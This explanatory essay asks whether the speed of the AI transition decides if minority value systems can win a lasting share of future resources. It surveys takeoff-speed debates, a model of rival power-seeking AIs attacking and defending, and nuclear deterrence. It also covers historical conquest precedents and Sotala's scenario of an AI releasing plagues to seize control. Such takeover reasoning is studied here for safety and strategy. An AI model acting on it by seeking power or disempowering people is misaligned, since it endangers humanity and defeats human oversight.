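# How the speed of the AI transition affects the chance to divide the future among rival values

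## What could be divided, and how speed might matter

Artificial intelligence may come to do nearly all work better than people can, and whoever directs it may then control resources far larger than today's world economy. People disagree about what those resources should be for. Suppose 1% of people want matter and energy to go towards creating as many happy lives as possible. They have no hope of running the world, but they want 1% of future resources for this purpose. Could they secure that share before AI overtakes people, while it is doing so, or at any time afterwards?

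The resources that could be divided include other stars and galaxies as well as money. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) describes cheap, generally intelligent machines that replace almost all human labour, including research, and plausibly raise economic growth by several orders of magnitude. Automated spacecraft that build copies of themselves would then bring other stars within reach. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) shaped much of this debate, noted that the observable universe holds more than one galaxy for every person alive, all apparently vacant. Most are too far away ever to reach, but 1% of the rest would still far exceed everything humans have used so far.

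A value system is a set of aims about what the future should contain, and a minority value system is one whose holders could not win control by themselves. A value system's share is the fraction of future resources that people or machines use to pursue its aims. The AI transition is the period in which AI goes from matching people at most work to far exceeding them, with the economic and political change that follows. An abrupt transition takes between a few days and about a year, and a gradual one takes several years to decades. Much of the literature calls these fast and slow "takeoff". Lock-in is an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely. A window is a period in which a group that could not win control can still obtain a lasting share.

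If the transition ends in lock-in, the 1% group can only win a negotiation before then. Without lock-in, it could lose every negotiation for a century and still win a later one.

### Two ways to measure speed

Bostrom sorted transitions by how long a machine takes to go from human level to far beyond it. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, lists his categories as fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years), and slow (decades or centuries). An abrupt transition, which takes a few days to about a year, therefore matches the longest of his fast cases and the quicker of his moderate ones. A takeoff of minutes or hours would also rule out anything that an abrupt transition leaves too little time for.

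Bostrom thought the length of a takeoff mattered because it affects what outsiders can do before it ends. In a slow takeoff, groups that feel they are losing out can organise campaigns, and states can negotiate treaties and work out how to enforce them. In a fast one, only preparations already in place matter. A moderate takeoff leaves too little time to build new institutions, but Bostrom thought the upheaval might give small groups disproportionate influence. Any concession they won would last only if they fixed it in permanent structures of power. So it isn't obvious that a minority should want the slowest possible transition.

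He expected a fast or moderate takeoff, and reasoned from a simple formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At the point Bostrom called the crossover, the system itself starts to supply most of that effort. From then on, the effort rises with the system's intelligence. If it rises in proportion, intelligence grows exponentially when recalcitrance is constant and faster when recalcitrance falls.

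The researcher Katja Grace, who summarised this chapter for a reading group in *Superintelligence 6*, did not think the argument held. She thought its most controversial premise was that rapid progress before the crossover would either become explosive by itself or soon bring the crossover about. She used Google as an example. If the company makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, the improvement saves them 0.05% of their time, which hardly speeds up the next improvement. A project has to produce a great many of its own inputs before its improvements substantially speed up its own progress.

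Paul Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, proposed a test based on world output instead of machine intelligence. Takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling over some four-year interval before the first one-year doubling begins. The order matters because any four years of growth that include a one-year doubling would automatically meet the four-year mark. At 3% growth a year, output doubles in about 23 years, while doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. Christiano was asking whether the world would have several years of such startling but survivable growth before growth became far faster. He expected so, because he thought somebody would build a slightly worse version of very powerful AI first, and that version would transform the world almost as much.

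Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing proponent of the fast view, rejected that last step in an online discussion (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). He pointed out that chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery that humans have but far less than a tenth of the human effect on the planet. He also expected regulation and other obstacles to keep weaker AI from raising world output much, so that growth might stay near 5% a year until an abrupt end.

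Another problem with the test is that AI can develop slowly and still fail it, as the post *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out. Suppose the part of the economy that AI drives quadruples every year, while the rest stays at 100. When the AI part reaches 50, total output is 150. A year later, the AI part is 200 and total output is 300. Output doubles in that year without having doubled over any earlier four-year period, even though the AI part grew at the same rate throughout. A group that watched only the output figures would get its warning very late.

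### The simple argument

Bostrom used the idea of a decisive strategic advantage to explain how speed would decide who gets a share. Such an advantage is a lead, in technology or other means, large enough to let its holder dominate the world. If someone gains one and uses it, the outcome is unipolar, meaning that one actor or coalition ends up in control. If several independent actors keep real power, the outcome is multipolar.

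The argument depends on how long the transition takes compared with the lag, the time by which the second actor trails the first. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) reports Bostrom's estimate that leaders in past technology races were typically a few months to a few years ahead. A one-week transition is much shorter than that, so the first project finishes before the second starts, gains a decisive advantage, and has no need to bargain with anybody. For the 1% group to get its share by agreement, somebody must have made that agreement before the week began, in a form the winner will honour.

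If the transition instead takes thirty years and the lag is still one year, both projects are under way almost the whole time, and neither is far enough ahead to ignore the other. Each still needs allies, customers and peaceful borders. The 1% group can offer votes, money or labour to either, and if a deal fails in year eight, it can try again in year fifteen.

This is the whole case for expecting one window in an abrupt transition and many in a gradual one. Bostrom was more confident of the first part than the second. He thought that two projects would almost certainly not go through a fast takeoff at the same time, that several probably would go through a slow one together, and that a moderate takeoff could go either way. Even if two projects overlap, the leader might still win outright. In his example, each project takes nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach superintelligence,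 and the second trails the first by six months. When the leader finishes, the follower is six months in, still three months short of the crossover.

Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord (2014) reached a similar view of slow takeoffs on commercial grounds. A company that develops advanced AI will probably license copies for many uses, and a slow takeoff gives competitors time to catch up, which makes a highly multipolar outcome more likely. They doubted whether such an outcome is good overall, but noted in its favour that it would stay closer to the existing balance of power in the short term and would depend less on any single AI, which might behave well while weak and turn on its makers once strong.

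They were concerned with safety rather than the division of resources, but their practical advice applies fairly well to both. They recommended pushing for a slow takeoff while aiming safety research at fast ones, since a fast takeoff leaves little time to do such research later. A minority could likewise hope for a gradual transition while putting its effort into agreements that would hold in an abrupt one.

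*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Human deliberation and institutional calendars would not speed up to match. At ten times the usual pace, a parliament with a four-year term would sit through forty years' worth of technological change. The paper lists agreements to share power among the measures that are feasible only if people work on them before the acceleration starts. On that view, even a gradual, ten-year transition could leave the 1% group nearly as dependent on advance agreements as a ten-week one.

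### Four links

The simple argument about AI speed and minority values has four steps: speed creates a lead, the lead gives control, the control becomes permanent, and permanent control determines what minorities end up with. Any of these steps can fail while the others hold.

An abrupt transition could leave several actors with power, none far ahead of the others. Suppose a company's AI goes from human level to far beyond it in six months, and the company immediately rents each new version to governments and firms in thirty countries. By the end, the AI surpasses humanity, but the thirty countries are using it for their own purposes. As Grace observed, an AI could surpass the rest of humanity's joint efforts without being a single strategic unit, and technologies usually spread to many users. The example depends on the company continuing to rent out new versions. If it kept the last two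 for itself, the simple argument would apply again.

A gradual transition could also end in a single winner. Bostrom described two powers that come through the first transition a few days apart, with neither dominant, into a world where research runs thousands of times faster than humans could manage. At a thousandfold speed-up, a three-day lead equals about eight years of research, which may be enough for the leader to win if there is a second breakthrough, such as a new kind of AI or a new weapon. Bostrom added that the advantage disappears if copying and espionage speed up as much as research does. The outcome depends on how quickly the breakthrough takes effect compared with everything else that is going on.

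Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff* describes a mixed case, in which AI improves gradually until it is somewhat short of human-level generality, then crosses a threshold and takes off abruptly. It suggests treating the run-up and the takeoff as separate questions. This seems right, and it matters to the 1% group, which would get years of visible warning but have only days to act once the takeoff began.

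Some of the evidence on this link is measurable, including records of how fast AI systems improve, how far the second developer trails the first, and how quickly methods spread. Forecasts extend those records into the future.

A lead in AI does not by itself bring control of anything else. In a reply that Grace published alongside her summary, Christiano calculated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. He later added that even then the team would produce only a modest fraction of total output. He also thought that if a firm became dominant through honest production, others would be more likely to seize its assets by force than it would be to seize theirs. But a jump in AI might be so sudden that nobody would have time to confiscate anything.

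The leader may also hesitate to seize power. Bostrom imagined a hundred people in a position to do so, sixty of whom could shut out the other forty. Thirty-five of the sixty might then shut out the remaining twenty-five, so each member has some reason to uphold the existing rules. A single AI with one set of goals, however, would not have this worry. Models of conflict, historical cases of small forces with superior technology, and models of economic growth help to show how large a lead must be to give the leader control.

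Control may not last, because rulers die, officials turn disloyal and rivals recover. Whether advanced AI would end all three is a matter of argument, since there is no record to measure. Permanence also does not require a single ruler. Five powers could sign an enforceable treaty that permanently divides space among them, leaving a sixth party that arrived a year later with nothing to bargain over. That would be lock-in with a multipolar outcome, and it could follow even a gradual transition.

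Finally, permanence can protect a minority as well as ruin it. Bostrom calls a world with one top-level decision-making agency a "singleton", and he counted a democracy, a tyranny and a strong set of self-enforcing global norms as possible examples. A world constitution that reserved 1% of resources for the 1% group would suit that group very well, and the more permanent the better, while a permanent tyranny with different values would give it nothing.

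Multipolarity doesn't guarantee the group a share either. If its members are spread evenly across five powers, and each power decides everything by majority vote, the group is a 1% minority in each and may get nothing from any of them. Its prospects depend on whether a powerholder (a person or group that decides how some part of future resources is used) shares its aims or could gain by trading with it. Models of representation and bargaining address these two possibilities. Scenarios and strategy games cover all four links at once but rely on invented facts, so they can show how a division might come about but not how likely it is.

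## Conflict models: when a head start becomes control

Whether a lead in AI gives control depends partly on whether the leader can use it before anyone else is ready. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers, built a small mathematical model of this in a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem, the question of whether one extremely capable AI or several will shape the future. The rivals in the model are AI systems that pursue power for themselves. The model also applies, more loosely, to states or companies that direct such systems.

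### The Lag-Attack-Defense model

The model has four quantities, all of them lengths of time:

- Takeoff time (TT) runs from the moment an AI comes into existence until it is free to pursue its own goals and able to plan and carry out an attack or a defence.
- Lag time (LT) is the gap between the start of the first AI's takeoff and the start of the second's.
- Attack time (AT) is how long an AI needs, after its takeoff, to plan and carry out an attack.
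- Defence time (DT) is how long it needs, after its takeoff, to plan and carry out a defence.

Takeoff in this sense can end well before an AI is superintelligent, so it may cover only part of the AI transition.

Suppose the first AI begins its takeoff on day 0. It can strike on day TT + AT. The second AI begins on day LT and has its defence ready on day LT + TT + DT. The first AI therefore wins if

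TT + AT < LT + TT + DT

Takeoff time appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

AT < LT + DT

So the leader wins if attack time is shorter than lag time plus defence time. In the model, a ten-year takeoff protects the follower no more than a ten-day one, because it delays the follower's defence by exactly as much as it delays the leader's attack. This counts against the simple argument that a long transition protects the follower.

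The result rests on strong assumptions. There are only two AIs, both take the same time to complete takeoff, and each knows which is ahead. The first never considers defending, the second never considers attacking, and both act as soon as they can. They meet only once, neither knows what the other has chosen, and they cannot bargain. An attack always succeeds against an undefended rival and always fails against a defended one. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also define an attack as permanently disempowering an undefended rival, so they assume that control lasts.

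### Putting numbers in

Nobody has measured attack or defence times for AI systems of this kind, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein begin by considering only the order of the three remaining times, from longest to shortest. There are six possible orders, and the last column of the table gives the probabilities they suggest for someone who expects a lag of months and attacks and defences that take days, with defences taking about half as long as attacks.

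| Order, longest first | Outcome | Example probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | One winner | 0.70 |
| Lag, defence, attack | One winner | 0.20 |
| Defence, attack, lag | One winner | 0.01 |
| Defence, lag, attack | One winner | 0.01 |
| Attack, lag, defence | Depends on the exact times | 0.04 |
| Attack, defence, lag | Depends on the exact times | 0.04 |

An attack succeeds if it takes less time than the lag and the defence combined, so it always succeeds when either one alone takes longer than the attack. If the attack takes longest, the outcome depends on the actual durations. A ten-day attack succeeds against a six-day lag and a five-day defence, but fails if the defence takes only three days. The first four rows add up to 0.92, so the chance of a unipolar outcome is at least 0.92 for anyone who holds these opinions. Someone who thought that attacks were slow and defences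 quick would get a much lower figure from the same table, so 0.92 is not a forecast.

The second method gives each time a normal distribution (a bell curve), with a mean and a standard deviation that measures its spread. In one example the lag averages 60 (say, days), attack time 6 and defence time 3, and the chance of a single winner is almost 100%. In the other, the averages are 15, 30 and 3, and the chance is about 0.3%. The results are so clear-cut because the standard deviations are all 3 or less, which assumes that we know every time to within a few days. If the standard deviations of the lag and the attack time in the second example were 10 instead of 3, the chance of a single winner would rise to about 20%. We don't know whether the relevant attack would take three days or three years, so the model's probabilities are unreliable, though it can show which times are worth arguing about.

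Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make a provisional case, based mostly on cybersecurity research, that attack time will be the shortest of the three. If an attacker and a defender each have the resources to find one flaw in the defender's software, they will probably find different flaws, and the attack will then succeed. Only a defender with the resources to find nearly all the flaws has the advantage. This is reasonable evidence about hacking, but much weaker evidence about how long it would take to subdue a country, which has soldiers, farms and power stations as well as software.

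### Does speed really cancel out?

Takeoff time cancels only if the other three times stay the same. An AI that gets through its own development faster would probably plan attacks and defences faster too. An example, in days, shows what could then happen:

| Case | Lag | Attack | Defence | Lag + defence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90 | 300 | 100 | 190 | Several survive |
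| Attack and defence ten times faster | 90 | 30 | 10 | 100 | One wins |
| Lag ten times shorter as well | 9 | 30 | 10 | 19 | Several survive |

In the second case, the attack takes 30 days, so it is over before the follower begins its ten-day defence, which starts 90 days late. At the starting figures, the attack takes 200 days longer than the defence and the lag is 90 days. One actor therefore wins whenever the factor by which attacks and defences speed up is more than about 2.2 (200 ÷ 90) times the factor by which the lag shrinks. So speed matters when it shortens attacks more than it shortens the lag.

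Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use a similar example to recommend limiting the resources that AIs can reach. If an attack takes 100 units of time, defence takes 50 and the defender starts 51 units late, the defender finishes at 101 and the attacker wins by one unit. If scarcity makes attack and defence both take half as long again but leaves the lag unchanged, the attack takes 150 and the defender wins by finishing at 126. Their claim about takeoff time is correct within the model, but it does not show that the pace of AI is irrelevant.

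Whether an abrupt transition would shorten the lag depends on why the second project is behind. If its chips arrived three months late, faster AI would not remove that delay. If it mainly copies the leader, faster copying could shrink the lag a great deal. Measurements of present lags help a little, but they come from a period when people still do much of the work.

The assumption of equal takeoff times also matters. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that anyone can drop it by giving each AI its own times. The leader then wins if

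AT < LT + DT + (the follower's takeoff time − the leader's takeoff time)

A follower that learns from the leader and gets through takeoff in 40 days instead of 100 makes up 60 days. A follower that spends extra time making its AI safe falls further behind. If the follower always takes 10% longer than the leader, it loses ten days in a 100-day takeoff but a year in a ten-year one. A gradual transition could therefore widen the gap between them, contrary to the simple argument.

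The leader's strength may matter as well as its timing, as in Bostrom's example of two projects six months apart. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reply that greater strength makes no difference in their model, where even a far stronger attacker cannot beat a completed defence. They acknowledge that this reply fails if relative strength affects the chance of success. Relative strength does affect that chance in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two states choosing between racing and pausing.

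Suppose the leader is six months ahead and its chance of winning equals its share of the two sides' combined capability. If capability doubles every year, the leader is 1.4 times as capable as the follower and has a 59% chance of winning. If capability doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable and has a 98% chance.

Even where takeoff time doesn't affect who wins, it affects how long everyone else has to make agreements. The leader attacks at takeoff time plus attack time (TT + AT), so a group with a minority value system has until then to get a promise from the eventual winner, or to persuade rivals to insist on one. With an attack time of 30 days, a ten-day takeoff leaves the group 40 days, and a ten-year takeoff leaves it a little over ten years.

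### Control without an abrupt transition

A leader could also gain control in a gradual transition if it became good enough at one kind of attack. Sotala argued in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (2016) that an abrupt takeoff is sufficient but not necessary for a decisive strategic advantage. He imagined an AI that is only moderately good at logistics and production but can design diseases faster than people can contain them. It releases several plagues, then uses legally bought drone factories to build its own infrastructure and take over what people have abandoned. Because defenders have to stop every attack, a small edge in the right field might be enough. Daniel Kokotajlo has also argued, from past technological leads, that an ordinary lead might suffice.

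Sotala added conditions that make this harder. The AI must keep its electricity running after it has destroyed the society that supplied it. It also needs a weapon that harms its opponents and spares whatever it depends on. An AI that cares about living people could not use a plague, and would need subtler methods and probably greater ability. The same goes for a human ruler, who could catch the disease.

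If Sotala is right, a group could lose influence suddenly even if AI progress is gradual. The 1% group might negotiate usefully with several powers for fifteen years and then find, within a few weeks, that only one is left.

### Why the leader might not attack

In the basic model the leader attacks automatically. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then let it weigh up the consequences. If p is its estimated chance of success, it attacks when

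p × (value of winning) + (1 − p) × (value of failing) > value of not attacking

Suppose the leader values a successful attack at 100, leaving its rival alone at 20, and a failed attack at 0. It attacks if it thinks its chance of success is above 20%. If failure would bring ruin, valued at minus 2,000, it needs a chance above about 96%. A leader that was 92% sure of success would attack in the first case and hold back in the second.

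They think that letting either side attack or defend changes little. The follower can win by attacking only if the leader leaves itself undefended or if AT + LT < DT, and it risks being attacked before it has a defence of its own. Uncertainty about who is ahead matters more, because an AI that may be second has good reason to build its defences first.

More rivals also help keep the outcome multipolar, since the leader must defeat them all. If the leader had an 80% chance of beating each of five rivals, and the contests were independent, it would have only a 33% chance of beating all five. But a single attack may defeat all rivals that run the same software, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein favour variety among AIs.

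They are less hopeful about bargaining. The follower could offer concessions, but the leader might accept them and attack anyway.

### Nuclear deterrence

In the model, the follower starts work on its defence only after its own takeoff. But a state with nuclear weapons already has a kind of defence, because it can threaten to destroy the attacker's cities. If that threat survives, even a very long lag does not give the leader control over that state.

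Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, made this objection in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. They argued that what matters is second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one. To remove it, the leader would have to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, disable the networks that carry launch orders, or build missile defences that could stop whatever was left.

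All three are very hard. Radar works poorly under water, and a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that misses one submarine may lose its own cities. The defender can also jam sensors, build decoys and play recordings of submarine noise. Cutting communications may not prevent retaliation either, since British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may order a launch if Britain has been destroyed. No leader can rehearse such an attack on the real target, because the rehearsal might look like the start of a war.

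Winter-Levy and Lalwani also doubted that greater wealth would solve the problem. The US economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times the output of North Korea. They still cannot force either government to give way on matters it considers vital. Whether one country could outgrow all the others is a separate question, but these cases suggest that even enormous growth might not give it control over a nuclear power.

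This protection doesn't cover everyone. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish a "strategic monopoly", which overturns the nuclear balance, from "subnuclear dominance", which lets a state subdue its adversaries while that balance holds. A leader with the second kind of power might leave Russia and China alone and still dictate terms to most other countries. Deterrence helps the 1% group, which has no missiles, only by keeping several powers in existence, one of which might listen to it.

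One reply to the objection is that AI may improve faster than states can adapt. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks a lead of mere months could be decisive after a rapid intelligence explosion, even against nuclear deterrents. Winter-Levy accepted that "windows of vulnerability" open if AI gives a state new advantages faster than its rivals can respond. He was particularly concerned about AI that finds missile launchers in data a state already collects, because a rival might not notice the change, whereas millions of new sensors in the ocean would be much easier to see. But he expected armed forces to take far longer to test and adopt a breakthrough than AI takes to produce it, and leaders to hesitate over an untested plan that had to work perfectly. The United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly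 to disarm the Soviet Union.

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) gives a different reply, based on cost. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker to keep up. If AI cuts the leader's price for an interceptor to $100,000, the leader can afford to stop every missile its rival can afford to build. Pimpale thinks AI could reduce the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. A leader could then buy radar satellites to look for submarine wakes, underwater drones to follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

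The tenfold figure looks optimistic. At the two rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale examined, the direct costs of supplying customers, including manufacturing and launches, made up 31% to 51% of spending. Those costs would remain even if AI did all the research and administration for free, so total spending would fall only two- or threefold. Pimpale also expects AI to take over much of the engineering work in manufacturing and to make components cheaper, but both would have to go very well to reach a tenfold reduction.

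Weapons also take time to build. If an attack on a nuclear power requires thousands of satellites, it might take five years to prepare, and a follower six months behind would have four and a half years to use comparable AI on its own defences. The follower might still be too poor to keep up, but this kind of attack suits a leader that is far ahead or whose factories have sped up as much as its research.

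Other specialists think AI may help the side that is hiding its weapons. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes Edward Geist's argument that AI could make military deception more effective, and so help deterrence hold. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report the political scientist James Fearon's view that even superintelligence would struggle against countermeasures. Rendall and colleagues consider the effects very hard to predict, and compare people who speculate about them to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat gorillas.

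Some formal models assume an answer to this dispute. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that the first actor to build an AI that matches human abilities and serves that actor's aims dominates everyone else completely, and that the loser cannot strike back. Given these assumptions, restraint unsurprisingly offers little protection. On present evidence, deterrence seems a serious obstacle to control in a gradual transition and a much less certain one in an abrupt transition.

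### Sabotage before the finish

Rivals may not wait to see whether their deterrents still work. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which any state that tries to gain dominance through AI can expect others to disable its project. Rivals might start with espionage and secret interference in training, move on to open cyberattacks on power or cooling, and as a last resort fire missiles at data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think the major AI powers are already in roughly this position, because such projects are hard to protect.

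The Lag-Attack-Defense model leaves out the possibility that a rival attacks with ordinary weapons while the leader's takeoff is still under way. If such attacks are possible, takeoff time matters again, because a three-year takeoff gives rivals about three years to notice the project, argue about it and act, while a ten-day takeoff might end before the first intelligence report reached a minister. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an assessment by the policy institute IAPS, likewise concludes that a takeoff over months to years would probably give China time to notice and respond to an American lead, while an unexpected jump might not.

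The arrangement could break down even in a gradual transition. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that it is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can sabotage it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that better security could leave missile strikes as the only way to sabotage a rival, and that this threat would be dangerously unstable. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States starting a war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless research, though either might take the risk if the other's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

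The standoff would give states a reason to accept inspections, since a state that can show its project is harmless is less likely to lose it. The 1% group could also use negotiations over inspections to ask for guarantees about how the eventual gains are shared. The group would have to ask fairly soon, because Hendrycks and colleagues do not intend the standoff to last for decades.

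## Historical comparisons: how large a technological lead has to be

Nobody can yet measure how long a lead in advanced AI would have to be to give its holder control, but states have held leads in other technologies. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, used those cases to argue that even a gradual transition could produce a single winner. He was answering people who expected AI to spread through trade and theft, as the machines of the Industrial Revolution did, so that nobody would get far enough ahead to dominate. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) takes much the same view as theirs, that if AI diffuses gradually, other states can probably keep rough military parity with the leader.

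### Thirty years at a faster pace

Kokotajlo thought that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it was thirty years earlier. He gave the Germany of 1939, if sent back to 1910, about a 90% chance of defeating everyone else combined. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and a fighter plane could shoot down planes thirty years older until it ran out of ammunition. The great powers kept one another in check because none ever had a thirty-year lead over all the others.

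He then considered Christiano's prediction that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. At those speeds, thirty years of progress would take between three years and about four months, so a lead of that length should be worth as much as a thirty-year lead used to be.

Kokotajlo thought one project might stay that far ahead, and he put the chance that one would be able to take over at 30% or more. He imagined projects that find new ideas and either publish or hoard them. Everyone can use the published ideas, but only the leader can use its own hoard, so it can know more than any rival without inventing more than the rest of the world combined. He expected leaks and espionage to speed up much less than research, because people and their institutions would still work at human speed. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project, the wartime American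 programme that built the atomic bomb, and still needed four more years to build its own. Investors or a government could fund a project while it sold nothing.

In his illustrative story, the leader's advantage shrinks to six months partway through. If progress were 10 to 100 times as fast, six months would equal 5 to 50 years at the old pace (he wrote 15 to 150). Progress would have to be 60 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution for that lead to equal thirty years.

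### The retraction

Kokotajlo later withdrew the argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explained that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time.

Suppose the leader's rivals find 100 useful ideas a year, and the leader has 300 that they lack. The leader is then three years ahead. If research speeds up tenfold, the rivals find 1,000 ideas a year and can match those 300 in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000 ideas that its rivals lack.

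Whether a leading project's hoard of ideas grows as research speeds up depends on where its ideas come from. Kokotajlo compared the projects to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but they remain three seconds apart. A leader that found all its own ideas would likewise stay three years ahead, and its hoard would grow to 3,000 ideas as research sped up. But if 90% of its new ideas come from public research, its lead in years shrinks sharply, as the gap in seconds would if a strong wind pushed both cars equally. Keeping a three-year lead would then be almost as hard as extending one to thirty years would have been in the twentieth century.

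The size of the lead also depends on how fast ideas leak. Suppose a follower invents nothing and learns each of the leader's ideas a year late. If research speeds up tenfold and leaks do not, the follower is still a year behind, but that year now contains ten years of progress at the old pace. If leaks also speed up tenfold, the follower is about five weeks behind, and the lead is still one year of progress at the old pace. Kokotajlo still expected leaks to speed up less than research, but he was no longer sure that this would outweigh the automatic shrinking of the lead.

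He still held that a lead of four months to three years would probably be enough in such a transition, and that leads of this length are fairly common. He gave up the claim that a project had a reasonable chance of keeping a lead for several years. But he thought a single company might manage it if it did about 30% of the strategically relevant research when the transition began. Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead and win a war, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company would not have to fight the US government if it could take the government over from inside through AI-assisted lobbying and activism.

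The thirty-year claim is also open to doubt. One reader objected that the German army of 1939, if sent back to 1910, would soon have stopped moving. It lacked the fuel and munitions for a long campaign, would have had no Soviet Union to trade with, and could not have got enough good steel and fuel from the factories of the time. Earlier armies could live off the land and use captured equipment, but by the First World War guns and railways were too specialised for that. Kokotajlo thought Germany could have seized western Europe first and reorganised its industry within a year or two, but conceded he might be wrong. An AI developer whose chips came from a rival's factories could have a similar supply problem.

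The same reader brought up Afghanistan. When the United States invaded in 2001, the country's serious weapons mostly dated from a war that had ended in 1989, but the United States still suffered a political defeat.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Kokotajlo's figure of thirty years comes from great powers, which already have a sizeable share of the world's strength. A company or a single AI would start much smaller and might need a much longer lead. But small forces have sometimes beaten very large ones with only modest technical advantages. Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, published by AI Impacts, describes three such cases.

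| Commander | Start | European force | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés | 1519 | About 500 at landing | Aztec capital fell in 1521 |
| Francisco Pizarro | 1532 | 168 | Spain fully controlled the Inca empire by 1572 |
| Afonso de Albuquerque | 1506 | Usually about 1,000 | Portugal held key Indian Ocean ports by 1513 |

The conquistadors' weapons were better than their opponents', but not overwhelmingly so. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo noted that their guns took two minutes to reload and that many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth. In several battles, Afonso's enemies had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo thought experience in strategy and diplomacy explained what weapons could not. Cortés and Pizarro each took an emperor hostage and ruled through him for a time. In Kokotajlo's view, conquest is largely a matter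 of persuading people to obey you, and each victory brings allies for the next battle.

Matthew Barnett, who commented on the post, thought disease explained far more. He cited estimates that smallpox killed 60% to 90% of the Inca population within a few years. It also killed the emperor and his heir, which set off the civil war that Pizarro found when he arrived. Kokotajlo answered that an empire 10,000 times stronger than its invaders would still be 1,000 times stronger after losing 90% of its strength. Barnett replied that a society loses much more than 90% of its strength when it loses its chain of command along with 90% of its people. Barnett's reply seems right, and it weakens two of the three cases. Disease played no part in Afonso's success, but he took ports rather than whole empires. Kokotajlo added a caveat about times of chaos to his conclusion, then removed it after reading three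 history books.

The other objection is that Cortés had local allies. For the final assault on the Aztec capital, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors. Calling this a victory of 500 men over millions leaves out nearly everyone who fought on his side. The peoples of Mexico were often hostile to one another and looked for allies, and many wanted help against the Aztecs.

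For a group with a minority value system, Cortés's allies are a better comparison than Cortés himself. The people of Tlaxcala joined him while he still badly needed help, and the Spanish gave them favoured status afterwards. The 1% group might similarly earn a share by helping one contender before the contest was over. But once the Aztecs had fallen, the Tlaxcalans depended on Spanish goodwill.

Three victories show that such conquests are possible, but not how often attempts succeed. Kokotajlo argued that three successes from one small region within a few decades were unlikely to be luck. Asked about failures, he guessed that six to twelve expeditions had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. Without a full list of attempts, nobody can use these cases to estimate a probability for AI.

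### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, which were far more powerful than any others, for a little over four years, but it did not use that lead to take control. Its monopoly lasted from its first test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949 (Asterisk, *How Long Until Armageddon?*). In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, Christiano guessed that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons would give a decisive strategic advantage and a two-year lead would not, but he asked people who knew the history better to correct him.

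The history suggests that the United States' four-year nuclear lead was too short to defeat the Soviet Union. According to Avey's *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, the Americans had 2 bombs in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Until mid-1948, only 30 to 35 bombers could carry them, and a crew of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb. When General Curtis LeMay ordered a practice attack late that year, not one crew hit the target. *The Sandia Pioneers* (American Diplomacy, 2002) reports that military planners thought they would need about 400 bombs to defeat the Soviet Union. In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, this means the attack would have taken longer to prepare than the lag lasted.

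The Soviet Union also had 175 army divisions, and American intelligence thought they could overrun continental Europe in about six months. US war plans therefore began with a retreat, followed by a slow bombing campaign while the United States raised an army large enough to invade. Avey concludes that the bombing alone would not have won the war.

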